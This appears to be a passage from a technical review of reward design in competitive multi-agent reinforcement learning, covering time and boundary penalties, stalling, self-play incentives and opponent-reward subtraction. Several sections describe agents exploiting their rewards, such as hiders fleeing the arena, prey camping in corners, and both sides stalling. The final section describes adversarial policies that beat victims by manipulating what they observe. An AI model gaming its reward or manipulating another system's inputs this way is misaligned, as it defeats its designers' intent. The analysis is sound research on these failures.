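Surrender is unattractive to the aggressive agent, even though its time penalty adds up to 14.4 over a full duel, more than the 10 it loses for a defeat. An agent knocked out from full health loses up to another 10 through the health reward. Discounting matters even more. At γ = 0.995, the time penalty for a full duel is worth only about 1.6 at the start, and the penalty would have to reach 0.05 per step, six times the actual penalty, before giving up became worthwhile. With the same rewards but no discounting, an agent that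 had lost most of its health early in a duel might do better to get knocked out than to hold out for a time-out.

The style settings clearly changed game length, but Oh and colleagues varied all three at once, so the time cost alone may not explain the difference. The defensive agent's games averaged almost exactly the 180-second limit, yet it beat the baseline about as often as the balanced agent did. If the game lengths come from those same matches, most of its wins must have come when time ran out. Stalling was apparently a reasonable strategy against the baseline.

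The aggressive agent did best against professional players, although twelve games is a small sample. The researchers learned in an interview that it succeeded partly because human players need breaks between fights, which the agent never gave them.

Halina and Guzdial (2022), in *Diversity-based Deep Reinforcement Learning Towards Multidimensional Difficulty for Fighting Game AI*, wanted agents of similar strength but different styles. They left out a penalty per step because it would have ruled out strategies that win by time-out. In the final stage of training, their agents received only 1000 for winning and −1000 for losing. For comparison, they trained three other agents with the same outcome rewards, a penalty of 1 per step, and 100 for a successful hit (for one agent, only a hit on an opponent in mid-move). They found that without the penalty, these three agents stalled or repeated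 actions in loops.

In a tournament between the two groups, the agents trained without a time cost won 85 matches, lost 55 and tied 10, with each match within the group counted once for each agent. The other group had no ties. All the ties were between Rushdown and Sweeper, which tied five of their ten matches. The missing time cost is not a clear explanation for these ties, because neither agent was passive. Rushdown attacks relentlessly, and Sweeper keeps its opponent on the floor with repeated low kicks. The groups also differed in how they trained, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the time cost.

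A time penalty can also be too small if other rewards outweigh it. Before HARL-A's robots wrestle, they practise pushing a block out of the ring. At each step they receive a reward for the block's distance from the centre, another for being close to the block, and a fixed time penalty. In the units of the formula, the distance reward reaches about 0.76 when the block is at the edge, and the closeness reward is at most 1. If the time penalty is smaller than their sum, a robot gains at every step by holding the block just inside the edge. Finishing is then worthwhile only if the one-off reward for pushing the block out is large enough. Peterson and colleagues do not give these values, so it is unclear whether their robots had an incentive to stall.

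### Time-outs during training

An agent can respond properly to a time limit only if it knows how much time is left. Suppose a wrestler in Bansal's sumo would win 30 per cent of the time if it attacked. Attacking is then worth −400, while stalling to the end is worth about −105 with 450 steps left and −951 with 10 left. The wrestler should therefore stall with 450 steps left and attack with 10 left, but if it cannot observe the clock, the two situations may look identical, and it then has to behave the same way in both.

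Bansal's sumo wrestlers and the fighting-game agents of Oh and colleagues observed the time remaining. Halina and Guzdial included it so that an agent could become more aggressive or more defensive near the end of a round. The observations that Al-Shedivat and colleagues list for RoboSumo cover positions, joint angles, velocities and contact forces, but not the time remaining. Some of their agents had a network with memory, which could in principle count steps. Agents without memory would find it hard to anticipate the draw penalty, and would probably learn to attack throughout the match instead of timing a final charge.

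The learning algorithm also has to handle the end of a game correctly. It evaluates actions using estimates of the return, which usually come from a second network called a critic. In the method of Bansal and colleagues, the final reward has a direct weight of (0.995 × 0.95)ⁿ in evaluating an action n steps earlier, which is only about 0.4 per cent at 100 steps. Most of the credit for a distant win or draw must therefore come through the critic's estimates. The researchers calculated these evaluations over whole games instead of fragments because the competition reward arrives only in the last step.

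The value an algorithm should assign to the last state of a game depends on why the game stopped. If the game truly ended, the last state is worth only its final reward. If it was interrupted, for example because the designer limits the length of training episodes to save computing time, the algorithm should add the critic's estimate of the rewards that would have followed. Standard software reports the two cases separately. *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, from the documentation of the MetaDrive driving simulator, lists "terminated" and "truncated" as separate signals that the environment returns after every step.

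A time-out in sumo is a true end, because the rules stop the match there and assign the final reward. Treating it as an interruption can cancel much of a draw penalty. Suppose a humanoid always stalls, receives a standing bonus of 5 per step and a draw penalty of 1000 every 500 steps, and has a critic that cannot observe the clock. The penalty averages 2 per step, which leaves a net reward of 3. If the algorithm treats every time-out as an interruption, the critic's estimate of the value of standing will approach about 3/(1 − 0.995) = 600, where 0.995 is the discount factor. Each time-out then counts as −1000 + 0.995 × 600, or about −400, instead of −1000, because the algorithm includes bonuses from a continuation that never takes place.

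Designers can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose a designer wants to train an evader for pursuits that last until capture, but stops each training game after 500 steps. If the algorithm treats that stop as a true end with a reward of 0, the evader learns to survive for 500 steps, even if that means running into a dead end where the pursuer would catch it on step 501.

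## Penalties for leaving the permitted area

An evader that is faster than its pursuer can always avoid capture by running away in a straight line. It then wins every game by time-out, and the pursuer never gets close enough to learn how to catch it. Designers of pursuit games therefore confine the agents to an area, usually by penalising those that leave. An agent that maximises its return will still leave whenever it gains more reward by leaving than the penalty takes away.

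### Four forms of penalty

Suppose an agent could raise its expected return by G by leaving the permitted area for n steps, if there were no penalty. The table shows when it should leave, ignoring discounting. The size of the penalty is m, E is the reward the agent receives if leaving ends the game, and V is the return it expects from playing on.

| Form of penalty | Leaving is worthwhile when |
|---|---|
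| One-off charge | G > m |
| Charge for every step outside | G > mn |
| Charge that rises towards and beyond the edge | G > the sum of the charges along the path |
| End of the game | E > V |

A penalty for each step outside the permitted area gives an agent a reason to return, whereas a one-off penalty gives it none once applied. The per-step total is small for a quick detour around an opponent but large for a long absence. With discounting, a per-step penalty of m adds up to at most m/(1 − γ), even if the agent never returns. That limit is 200m at γ = 0.995 but only 20m at γ = 0.95.

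A rising penalty can start before the agent reaches the boundary, while it still has room to turn back. With the other three forms of penalty, an untrained agent learns where the boundary is only by crossing it.

If leaving ends the game and counts as a loss, E equals L. Continuing to play then cannot be worse than leaving, unless a time penalty or another penalty that accumulates during play makes it better to lose quickly.

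### A rising charge in a game of tag

*Simple Tag*, a game in the widely used multi-agent library PettingZoo, has a boundary penalty that rises as the prey moves farther out. By default, three predators chase one prey around two obstacles for 25 steps, but setting the number of predators to one makes the game one-against-one. At each step, the prey loses 10 points for every predator touching it, and play continues after a touch. The prey is faster than the predators, with a top speed of 1.3 compared with 1.0, and according to the documentation, it would "run to infinity" without the boundary penalty.

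At every step, the code measures the prey's distance x from the centre along each axis and subtracts a charge:

- nothing if x is below 0.9;
- 10(x − 0.9) if x is between 0.9 and 1.0;
- exp(2x − 2), but never more than 10, if x is 1.0 or greater.

The prey's penalty is the sum of the penalties for the two axes. The predators have no penalty for leaving, so they can follow the prey out. The next table compares the penalty on one axis with the penalty for a touch.

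| Distance from centre | Charge per step | Steps that cost as much as one touch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | None |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 20 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 2.0 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| 2.15 or more | 10 | 1 |

The penalty reaches its cap where exp(2x − 2) = 10, at x = 1 + ln(10)/2, or about 2.15. Beyond that point, running further along the same axis does not increase the penalty, and moving back slightly does not reduce it. A learning algorithm that tries small changes therefore gets no signal that the prey should turn back.

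The penalty also oddly rises more slowly just outside the boundary at 1.0 than just inside it. The rate drops from 10 per unit of distance to 2, and does not return to 10 until x is about 1.8. A prey already at the boundary can therefore go somewhat further for little extra penalty.

Whether the prey should leave the area to avoid a touch depends on how long it will be outside. If each step lasts 0.1 units of time, a prey at top speed covers 0.13 per step. If it starts at 0.9 and runs straight out, its penalties total about 9.5 over the first five steps, slightly less than the penalty for one touch, and about 44 over ten. A prey that can avoid a certain touch only by running out should therefore run if five steps remain. If ten remain, it should accept the touch unless it expects at least four more. However, the prey observes positions and velocities but not the time remaining, so an agent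 without memory cannot learn to save this escape for the end.

The number of predators also matters. In the one-against-one game, constant contact costs the prey 10 per step, exactly the maximum charge on one axis. It therefore gains nothing by choosing permanent exile over permanent contact. If three predators surround it, contact costs 30 per step, and running out along one axis costs at most 10. The cap is high enough to deter a prey in a duel, but not one that expects a crowd. (A prey that runs out diagonally can pay up to 20, because the code charges each axis separately.)

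PettingZoo's code also contains a shaping reward, off by default, that gives the prey 0.1 for each unit of distance from each predator. With this reward on, a prey beyond 2.15, where the boundary penalty is capped, increases its reward by running further away, because the distance reward keeps growing and the penalty does not. Returning to the permitted area would usually still give a higher reward, but each small step back would lower the reward until the prey was below 2.15 again.

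The game's makers have moved it to a new package, MPE2. Its version of *Simple Tag* keeps the boundary function and adds two options that change the function's effect. One is a training sequence in which the prey moves at 50 per cent of its normal speed, then 75 per cent, then full speed. At 75 per cent its top speed is 0.975, still just below a predator's. The prey therefore cannot escape by running in a straight line until the last stage, and by then it may have learned to dodge inside the area instead.

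The other option ends the game once predators are touching every prey at the same time. In a duel, the prey loses 10 at the first touch and receives no further penalties. A prey that has run far outside should therefore let the predator catch it if many steps remain, because it would lose about 34 by returning at top speed from where the penalty reaches its cap. The boundary penalty would encourage the prey to surrender, much as an excessive time penalty does.

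### Ten points in hide-and-seek

In a hide-and-seek game with simulated physics, whether the penalty deters agents depends on whether it applies once or repeatedly. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of one to three hiders against teams of one to three seekers. The hiders receive +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite. The first 40 per cent of a game's 240 steps are a preparation phase without reward. Agents also receive −10 if they go too far outside the play area, beyond an 18-metre square.

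Baker and colleagues' paper does not specify whether an agent receives the −10 penalty once or at every step outside, and neither does OpenAI's summary of the work. The two readings imply very different behaviour. A lone hider that a seeker would otherwise keep in view raises its reward from −1 to +1 per step by escaping. This gain of 2 per step offsets a one-off penalty after five steps and could total 288 over the 144 scored steps. If the penalty recurs, the hider receives −9 per step outside, compared with −1 for standing in full view, so it should never leave for good.

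Baker and colleagues saw hiders flee the environment while shielding themselves with boxes, and list this among the ways agents exploited inaccuracies in the design. They do not specify which penalty, if any, those hiders faced. Fleeing would be sensible if there were no penalty or a single penalty of 10, but a poor choice if the penalty were 10 per step. The behaviour therefore favours the first two possibilities, although the hiders may have faced the per-step penalty and been slow to learn from it.

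In a larger team, a hider gains less by running away alone, because the whole team still receives −1 if a seeker sees one of the others. A hider may also be able to avoid the boundary penalty by leaving during the preparation phase. If "zero reward" during that phase also cancels the boundary penalty, a hider can spend 96 steps outside without a penalty. If the penalty applies only once, when the hider crosses the line, the hider might then stay outside without ever receiving it.

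Agents can also get around a boundary by moving objects across it. In the main game, hiders learned to drag ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there so that seekers could not use them to climb into a shelter. Ramps outside the area would be even harder for seekers to use. In a simpler version of the game with a fixed room, Baker and colleagues also penalised both sides for taking an object outside the play area.

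### Camping in corners

Solid walls prevent agents from leaving but create corners where they can hide. Ivanov and Palamas (2022), in *Collective Adaptation in Multi-Agent Systems*, trained groups of 15 or 60 prey in a walled rectangle with a predator that followed fixed rules and did not learn. Each prey received 0.5 for eating, −1 when the predator caught it, and −0.5 for hitting a wall. Without the wall penalty, the prey showed what the researchers call lazy behaviour, "picking a corner" and staying there until the episode ended, and their policies made no significant progress.

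Ivanov and Palamas explain this as a preference for an easy zero over a positive reward that takes effort. However, their reward function does not penalize effort. A foraging prey risks capture, but two pieces of food offset one capture. Even if a prey in a corner is completely safe, foraging is therefore better as long as the prey eats more than twice per capture. A trained prey could probably manage that, since new food appears as soon as a prey eats the old. If so, corner camping was a local optimum that the prey settled into before they became good at foraging.

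Ivanov and Palamas also describe the wall penalty as equivalent to a small penalty for idleness, but a prey standing still in the open incurs no wall penalty. The penalty discourages the prey from pressing into corners, and the open field is not a safe place to rest when the predator is 25 per cent faster. This probably explains why penalizing wall contact made the prey move. They illustrate the camping with a picture but give no measurements from the runs without the penalty, so the size of the effect is unknown.

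A wall penalty can also interfere with escape. The penalty for hitting a wall is half the penalty for capture, so hitting one improves a prey's expected reward only if it lowers the chance of capture by more than 50 percentage points. Under these rewards, a prey that could cut the risk from 80 to 40 per cent by scraping along a wall does better to avoid the wall and accept the higher risk.

Baker and colleagues varied such a penalty while keeping the rest of the game the same. In their food protection game, three hiders guard 50 food pellets from two seekers in a walled area. Seekers gain 3 for each pellet they collect, and hiders lose 3. Hiders also receive −1 for being too close to a wall after the preparation phase, a penalty meant to keep them near the food. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the pellets, but the hiders used the preparation phase to push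 the immobile seekers into a corner and then trapped them there with long boxes.

| Penalty for being near a wall | Training samples needed | What the hiders did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 billion | One hider stayed in the trap with the seekers |
| After the preparation phase | 70 billion | All hiders left the corner after trapping the seekers |
| Throughout the game | 140 billion | Hiders stayed near the centre and pushed the seekers with a long box |

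The trap appeared in all three versions, so the penalty did not determine the strategy, but it made the strategy take up to four times as long to learn and changed where the hiders stood. If the penalty applies at every step, a hider that stayed in the corner for the second half of the 200-step game would lose 100 in reward, as much as the hiders lose when the seekers eat 33 pellets. The hider would then have a strong reason to leave once the trap is shut. With the penalty in force from the start, the hiders could not follow the seekers to the wall without losing reward, but a long box let them push from a distance.

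### When leaving costs as much as losing

The penalty shoot-out of Bansal and colleagues ends at once if the defender leaves its goalkeeping area, which extends 3 units from the goal. The defender then receives −1000, the same as for conceding a goal. A defender that is certain to concede therefore gets the same return whether it leaves or stays, unless rewards are discounted, in which case staying is slightly better because it postpones the loss.

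The rule also prevents some good defending. A human goalkeeper often runs out to narrow the angle of a shot, but this defender would lose the game by going 4 units out, even if it then stopped the ball. The designers accept this to keep the defender by its goal. A simulated humanoid may also stumble over the line, and a game that ends there gives neither side any practice at shooting or saving. A penalty for each step outside would let the game continue, but the defender might then accept the penalty in order to tackle the kicker.

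If leaving the area ends the game with a loss for the agent and a win for the opponent, the opponent can also try to win by forcing the agent out. The next section describes this for drones.

The penalty for leaving the permitted area can be larger than the penalty for defeat. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) trained teams of two fighter aircraft in simulated combat on a flat map. An aircraft is destroyed if it touches the edge of the map or if an opponent hits it, but its policy receives −5 for touching the edge and −2 for being hit. The reward for a kill is between 1 and 2.

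The researchers give two reasons for this difference. First, aircraft leave the area less often than opponents shoot them down, so a larger penalty ensures that leaving still affects the total. Second, an aircraft that destroys two opponents and then hits the boundary should end with a negative total, which a penalty of −5 ensures because two kills earn at most 4.

Neither reason shows that −5 is the right penalty. A rare event gives the learning algorithm few examples, and a larger penalty makes each one count for more. That may speed up learning, but it also changes which risks are worth taking. Whether the total reward is negative matters even less. An aircraft that has already scored two kills keeps that reward whether it leaves or not, so its decision depends only on what it can still gain or lose. A negative total would matter if the only alternative to leaving were a game in which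 nothing happened.

If a route near the edge carries a 10 per cent risk of leaving the map, its expected boundary penalty is 0.5, so the reward favours the route only if it lowers the chance of an enemy hit by more than 25 percentage points. But the team loses one aircraft in either case, so a reduction of just over 10 points would be enough to justify the route. A policy trained on this reward is therefore likely to stay too far from the edge and take too many hits.

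Selmonaj and colleagues also trained a commander, a separate policy that tells each aircraft whether to fight or flee. The commander receives −2 when an aircraft leaves and −1 when an opponent destroys one, so the same route would have to lower the risk of a hit by 20 percentage points to offset the risk of leaving. The commander reconsiders its orders whenever an aircraft comes within 5 km of the edge, which gives it a chance to prevent an exit without an additional penalty.

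Even the penalty of 5 did not keep aircraft inside the permitted area once Selmonaj and colleagues rewarded them for fleeing. The policy for fleeing normally received only penalties. One variant added 0.1 per step when the aircraft was more than 13 km from an opponent and subtracted 0.1 when it was closer than 6 km. A second variant gave the bonus only if the aircraft was also flying faster than 600 knots, and applied the penalty only if it was also flying slower than 300. The aircraft trained without either bonus survived longest. Those trained with the speed condition suffered more defeats, and in replays they left the area more often.

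The researchers suggest that aircraft collected enough bonuses to keep their total positive even after a penalty. Again, the sign of the total should not matter. A destroyed aircraft also loses its future bonuses, so the bonus makes survival more valuable, by up to 0.1/(1 − 0.95) = 2 at the study's discount factor of 0.95. The aircraft more likely left by accident because they were flying too fast to turn in time. The more agile of the two aircraft types turns at 5 degrees per second at most, so its turning radius is 3.5 km at 600 knots and 5.3 km at its top speed of 900 knots. The training map was only 30 km across, and an aircraft trying to stay 13 km from its opponents will often be near the edge. (The other type cannot fly faster than 600 knots, so under the printed formula it could never earn the speed bonus.) If this explanation is right, removing the reward for speed would help more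 than increasing the boundary penalty.

Other designers penalize the two kinds of loss equally. *Light Aircraft Game* (Cao, 2025) describes a combat simulator in which the boundary is the ground, and an aircraft loses 200 whether it crashes or is destroyed by a missile. Diving to dodge a missile therefore raises its expected reward whenever the dive lowers the total risk of losing the aircraft, which is the right incentive. Two smaller penalties, each between −1 and 0, apply when the aircraft flies dangerously low or flies too slowly at low altitude. The design thus combines a penalty that rises near the boundary with a large one at the boundary itself. The rising penalty distorts tactics only slightly as long as the aircraft stays low only briefly. Cao reports total rewards but not how often aircraft crashed, so the results do not show whether the smaller penalties reduced crashes.

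### Changing the arena instead

A designer can also make leaving impossible, for example with walls, so that no penalty has to be chosen. Baker and colleagues ran hide-and-seek between one hider and one seeker with and without walls, using the same range of boxes and random starting positions. With walls, the agents went through all six stages of strategy the researchers had identified, from simple chasing to locking away every box a seeker could use. Without walls, they reached only two, and the hiders ran away using boxes as movable shields. However, the version without walls had no interior walls either, and hiders used those to build shelters, so it is unclear how much the outer boundary contributed.

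A second possibility is to join opposite edges of the map to form a torus, so that an agent that runs off the right side reappears on the left. Grupen, Lee and Selman (2022), in *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling*, used a torus for a game in which three learning pursuers chase a single evader. They built on an earlier pursuit game that penalised agents for leaving the camera's view. A penalty would not have affected this evader because it does not learn. It follows a fixed formula that steers it into the widest gap between pursuers, so on an open plane it would keep running.

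Grupen and colleagues argue that the torus has further advantages. On an open plane, pursuers slower than the evader get at most one chance to catch it, and usually succeed only from favourable starting positions. On a torus they can regroup and try again, as predators do in nature. The designer can place the agents at random and needs no reward for staying in the area. A torus also has no corners for agents to camp in.

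The torus's lack of corners is also a drawback in a one-against-one game, because the pursuer cannot pin the evader against anything. The three pursuers learned to catch an evader twice as fast as themselves, but only by approaching from different sides. Pursuers that ignored one another and ran straight at the evader stopped succeeding once they were no longer faster than it. A single pursuer on a torus would presumably have the same trouble. The evader would stay nearby instead of running ever farther away, but it would still win by time-out.

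The joined edges can also produce a stand-off. Grupen and colleagues examined a game in which three such straight-line pursuers moved at 40 per cent of the evader's speed. One was equally far from the evader in both directions around the torus, and it kept switching between left and right as one route or the other became shorter. The other two approached from above and below, and the evader zigzagged between all three for 60 steps until a gap opened. Each pursuer was ignoring the other two, but their movement looked like coordinated encirclement, and the researchers' measure of coordination rose slightly.

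## How one agent's shaping terms change the other agent's incentives

The calculations so far treated the opponent's behaviour as fixed. In self-play, the opponent also learns to maximise a reward, usually one with similar bonuses and penalties. If both agents collect a bonus for as long as a match lasts, both gain from a long match. If a penalty makes one agent avoid certain places or manoeuvres, the other can learn to exploit that.

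### Attack or wait

In a ring game with W = 1, L = −1, D = 0 and a limit of 500 steps, two equally good wrestlers choose at the start whether to attack or wait. If either attacks, the match ends with a winner at step 100. A wrestler that attacks a waiting opponent wins 60 per cent of the time, and if both attack, each wins half the time. The table gives their average undiscounted returns. The last column adds a bonus of 0.01 for every step upright, assuming that both stay on their feet until the match ends.

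| Wrestler A | Wrestler B | Outcome reward only (A, B) | With standing bonus (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Attacks | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Attacks | Waits | 0.2, −0.2 | 1.2, 0.8 |
| Waits | Attacks | −0.2, 0.2 | 0.8, 1.2 |
| Waits | Waits | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |

Without the bonus, the two returns always add up to zero, and attacking is better by 0.2 whatever the opponent does. With the bonus, the returns add up to 2 if either wrestler attacks and to 10 if neither does, so the game is no longer zero-sum. Mutual waiting is now a Nash equilibrium, because a wrestler that switched to attacking would get 1.2 instead of 5.

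Mutual attack remains an equilibrium, since waiting against an attacker returns 0.8 instead of 1. Which equilibrium two learners reach depends on where they start. Waiting gives the higher return when the opponent waits more than 5 per cent of the time, so two wrestlers that start by choosing at random will both learn to wait more often. They don't need to communicate, because each is following its own reward. Even a bonus just above 0.0005 per step, about 0.25 over the match, makes mutual waiting an equilibrium.

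The table leaves out late attacks. If an attack would end the match less than 20 steps early, its average gain of 0.2 exceeds the lost bonuses. An opponent that expected such an attack would do better to attack one step sooner, and repeating this reasoning moves the attack back to the start of the match. Learning agents, however, adjust only to the games they have played and do not reason backwards like this.

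A small table of this kind can match what trained agents do. *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (2025) studied two agents that had to reach targets without colliding, and condensed their rewards into a table with two strategies, going straight and avoiding the other agent. If both go straight they crash, and if one avoids the other it loses a little time. In the two equilibria, one agent goes straight and the other makes way, and the trained agents settled into those roles.

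Training against varied opponents may not prevent joint stalling. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) found that training with a diverse mix of partners was enough to produce cooperation in general-sum games, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes as games where agents are neither fully cooperative nor fully opposed. The agents learned to adapt to their partners during play, which let each push the other into cooperating. That study wanted cooperation, but a standing bonus also makes a wrestling match a general-sum game, and there the same tendency would be a fault because it could lead both agents to stall.

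### A wargame in which both sides turned passive

In *MiniHedgemony*, Wang and Soatto describe what may be joint stalling in a two-player game. They simplified Hedgemony, a RAND wargame about dividing limited defence resources, into a 20-turn contest in which an attacker and a defender choose their moves simultaneously. Each side trained first against a rule-based opponent for 150 million steps, then against saved earlier versions of the other side.

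With the game's own scoring, the agents improved steadily over about 50 generations, and later versions consistently beat earlier ones. The attackers' Elo rating rose from below 300 to nearly 1600, and the defenders' from about 1000 to nearly 2000. Wang and Soatto then tried two additions to the reward, keeping the rules and starting conditions the same. A loss-averse version penalised bad outcomes more heavily, and an action-cost version penalised unnecessary or high-cost moves. Play became passive and many games timed out. In several runs, both sides learned to preserve their scores instead of forcing a decisive result.

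The researchers suggest that the game already rewards caution, so the additions rewarded it a second time. A higher break-even probability for attacking may be a related cause. Suppose a loss gives −2 instead of −1, while a win still gives 1 and a time-out 0. The break-even probability then rises from 50 per cent to (0 + 2)/(1 + 2), or about 67 per cent. Two equal opponents cannot both expect to win two fights in three, so neither should start one. Every decided game now lowers their combined reward by 1, while a time-out leaves it unchanged. A penalty on actions works in a similar way, because both sides lose less reward by doing little.

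The evidence is weak, however, because it comes from a student project report whose text gives neither the time-out rates nor the size of the added penalties. Wang and Soatto had planned to compare playing styles only once later generations reliably beat earlier ones, and the runs with added penalties became unstable before that happened. The agents may therefore have been passive because they had not learned to play. Training was also unstable in an earlier set-up, where performance improved, collapsed and only partly recovered until the researchers limited how far the policy could drift.

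The report's footer is dated 2025, but the report is probably from 2026. Stanford's *cs224r final projects* lists it with *Reinforcement Learning for Figgie* (Yang, 2026), which is dated June 7, 2026, and Stanford's course page, *CS 224R Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separates the 2025 and 2026 reports.

### Subtracting the opponent's reward

A designer can make any two-agent game zero-sum by subtracting each agent's reward from the other's. If the original rewards are r₁ and r₂, the agents train on

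r₁′ = r₁ − r₂ and r₂′ = r₂ − r₁,

which always add up to zero. Suppose both agents receive the same bonus b in a given step, plus other rewards x₁ and x₂. Then

r₁′ = (b + x₁) − (b + x₂) = x₁ − x₂,

and the bonus disappears. In the ring game, a wrestler that attacks at the start gives up 4 in future bonuses, but its opponent loses 4 as well. After subtraction, attacking a waiting opponent returns 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, and mutual waiting returns 5 − 5 = 0. Attacking is again the better choice whatever the opponent does.

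OpenAI used this method for OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. In the game, two teams of five characters, called heroes, try to destroy each other's base. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the researchers subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward. OpenAI (2018) explained that they did this "to prevent the agents from finding positive-sum situations", in which both teams gain.

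Without subtraction, two teams that left each other alone and gathered gold could both have collected large rewards. A hero received 0.006 for each unit of gold it gained, so 1000 units earned it 6, more than the 5 it received for winning. Subtracting the other team's reward leaves only the difference between their incomes. The researchers also multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, because later stages of the game otherwise produced most of the reward. This must also have made a long quiet game less attractive, since 1000 units of gold gained after 40 minutes earned only about 0.8.

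Subtracting the opposing team's reward also means the designer doesn't need to write separate rewards for defence. Each attacking hero earned 2.25 for destroying one of the outermost towers, so each defending hero lost 2.25 and had an incentive to protect the tower. OpenAI's post does not compare these agents with others trained without subtraction, so how much it contributed is unknown.

Shared penalties cancel as well, including the ones designers introduce to prevent stalling. If both agents receive D for a time-out, each receives D − D = 0 after subtraction. A win becomes W − L and a loss L − W, and the break-even probability is

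(0 − (L − W))/((W − L) − (L − W)) = 1/2,

whatever the original payments were. For a last-moment attack, subtraction would raise the threshold from 0 to 50 per cent in the sumo of Bansal and colleagues, and from 25 to 50 per cent in RoboSumo. A time cost that both agents pay at every step would also vanish. To keep these measures, a designer can subtract only the shaping bonuses and leave the draw penalty and the time cost as they are.

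Subtraction also prevents the average reward from showing progress. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) trained a language model against itself on a strictly competitive version of the negotiating game Deal or No Deal. The mean score was zero in every round of training, so the researchers tracked how often games ended in a valid agreement. That rate rose in self-play, but the strategies worked poorly against GPT-4.

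### When an opponent's penalty becomes a reward

Bonuses cancel only while both agents collect them. If a game with the humanoid sumo reward of Bansal and colleagues continued after a fall, subtracting the opponent's reward from the standing wrestler's would give the standing wrestler 5 − (−5) = 10 for every step its opponent stayed on the floor. At their discount factor of 0.995, receiving 10 per step forever has a discounted value of 2000, the same as a win after subtraction, so the standing wrestler would have little reason to finish the match.

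More generally, subtracting the opponent's reward from the agent's turns a penalty of m for the opponent into a gain of m for the agent. A penalty meant to teach one agent to avoid crashing therefore also rewards the other for making it crash. For example, OpenAI Five's heroes lost 0.15 for each second they spent outside an assigned part of the map, which forced them to try different positions during training. If the subtraction also covered this penalty, each enemy hero gained 0.03 for every second that one opponent was out of place. Enemy heroes then had a small incentive, unrelated to winning, to drive a hero out of its assigned area.

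The incentive could be much larger for drones. In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026) trained a pursuer drone to catch an equally agile evader in a net. When the pursuer catches the evader, it gains 10 and the evader loses 10. A drone that hits the ground or leaves the arena loses 30, and the game ends. If the evader's reward were fully subtracted from the pursuer's, the pursuer would receive 20 for a catch and 30 for an evader's crash, so it would gain more by forcing the evader into the ground than by catching it.

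Gavin and colleagues give neither drone a reward when the other crashes or leaves. Gavin and Bronz (2026), in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, keep this rule for teams of three pursuers against one evader because they want the drones to learn pursuit and evasion rather than ways of making an opponent crash. Their comparisons vary the choice of training opponents and the type of control command but not the reward for an opponent's crash, so they did not test the rule against an alternative.

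Even when an agent receives zero reward for its opponent's crash, it still gains from the crash if it expects a negative return from playing on, because a crash ends the game. In the three-against-one version, each pursuer loses 0.04 per step until the evader is caught, and the evader gains the same amount. Pursuers with no prospect of a catch would therefore each avoid losing 20 if the evader crashed with 500 steps left. An evader that is about to be caught avoids a loss of 10 if a pursuer crashes first. The pursuers still receive 10 more for a catch than for a crash at the same moment, so the rule correctly ranks a catch above a crash.

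A designer could probably remove the remaining incentive by treating the crash as an interruption, rather than a true end, for the agent still flying. That agent would then, on average, neither gain nor lose from the crash.

Crashes were common in some pairings even though no agent was rewarded for them. Gavin and Bronz tested each combination of pursuers and evader over 10,000 games. Pursuers trained only against a rule-based evader crashed in 84 per cent of games against the strongest learned evader, compared with 8 per cent for pursuers trained against a varied pool of learned evaders. The difference suggests that many crashes happened because the pursuers were poorly prepared for such an agile opponent, though the evader may also have learned manoeuvres that provoke crashes.

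### Using the opponent's penalty as a wall

An agent can benefit from its opponent's penalties even when they are not added to its own reward. In both drone studies, the evader learned to fly close to the arena walls because the pursuers avoided the boundary. The pursuers had reason to avoid it, since the penalty for leaving the arena is 30 and the reward for a catch is only 10. If we ignore the smaller terms, a pursuer should attempt a catch near the wall only if it is more than three times as likely to succeed as to leave the arena. An attempt with a 60 per cent chance of a catch and a 25 per cent chance of leaving has an expected reward of 6 − 7.5 = −1.5, so the pursuer does better to hold back. Increasing the boundary penalty to prevent more exits would make the wall even safer for the evader.

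The researchers responded by adding a buffer zone along the walls that penalises only the evader. In the three-against-one study, the evader had to stay within a central volume of 12 × 12 × 6 metres, about 5 per cent of the 32 × 32 × 16 metre arena. The pursuers then learned to exploit this penalty by splitting up, pushing the evader towards the edge of its zone and positioning themselves as if it would not cross. Gavin and Bronz say that the restricted area affects the drones' behaviour and the practical relevance of the results. A real intruder would have no reason to stay inside the zone, so these pursuers might do worse against one.

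The same penalty also affected how well the pursuer learned. In the one-against-one study, Gavin and colleagues attribute the evader's slow progress partly to its boundary term. The evader took longer to reach high-speed flight, and the pursuer meanwhile became too specialised in catching a predictable target. Once the evader learned to dodge, the pursuer's return fell sharply until it found a new strategy, even though its own reward function had not changed. A shaping term on one agent can therefore cause what looks like a training failure in the other.

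### Opponents that collapse without any shaping

Falls and crashes can also win games when agents are rewarded only for the outcome. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained agents to beat fixed opponents, called victims, that Bansal and colleagues had produced by self-play. The attacking agents' only rewards were a positive one for winning and a negative one for losing or drawing. They trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent of the victims' training.

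In You-shall-not-pass, the attacking agent played the blocker. It never stood up but lay on the floor in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. This blocker won 86 per cent of its games, compared with 47 per cent for a normal one. A blocker that lay motionless won less than 1 per cent, so lying on the ground was not enough to topple the runner.

To find the cause, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's observation of its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. The runner then beat the contorted blocker 99 per cent of the time. Against a normal blocker, the same change raised the runner's losses from 47 to 78 per cent of games. The attacker had therefore won by influencing what the runner observed, not by blocking its path.

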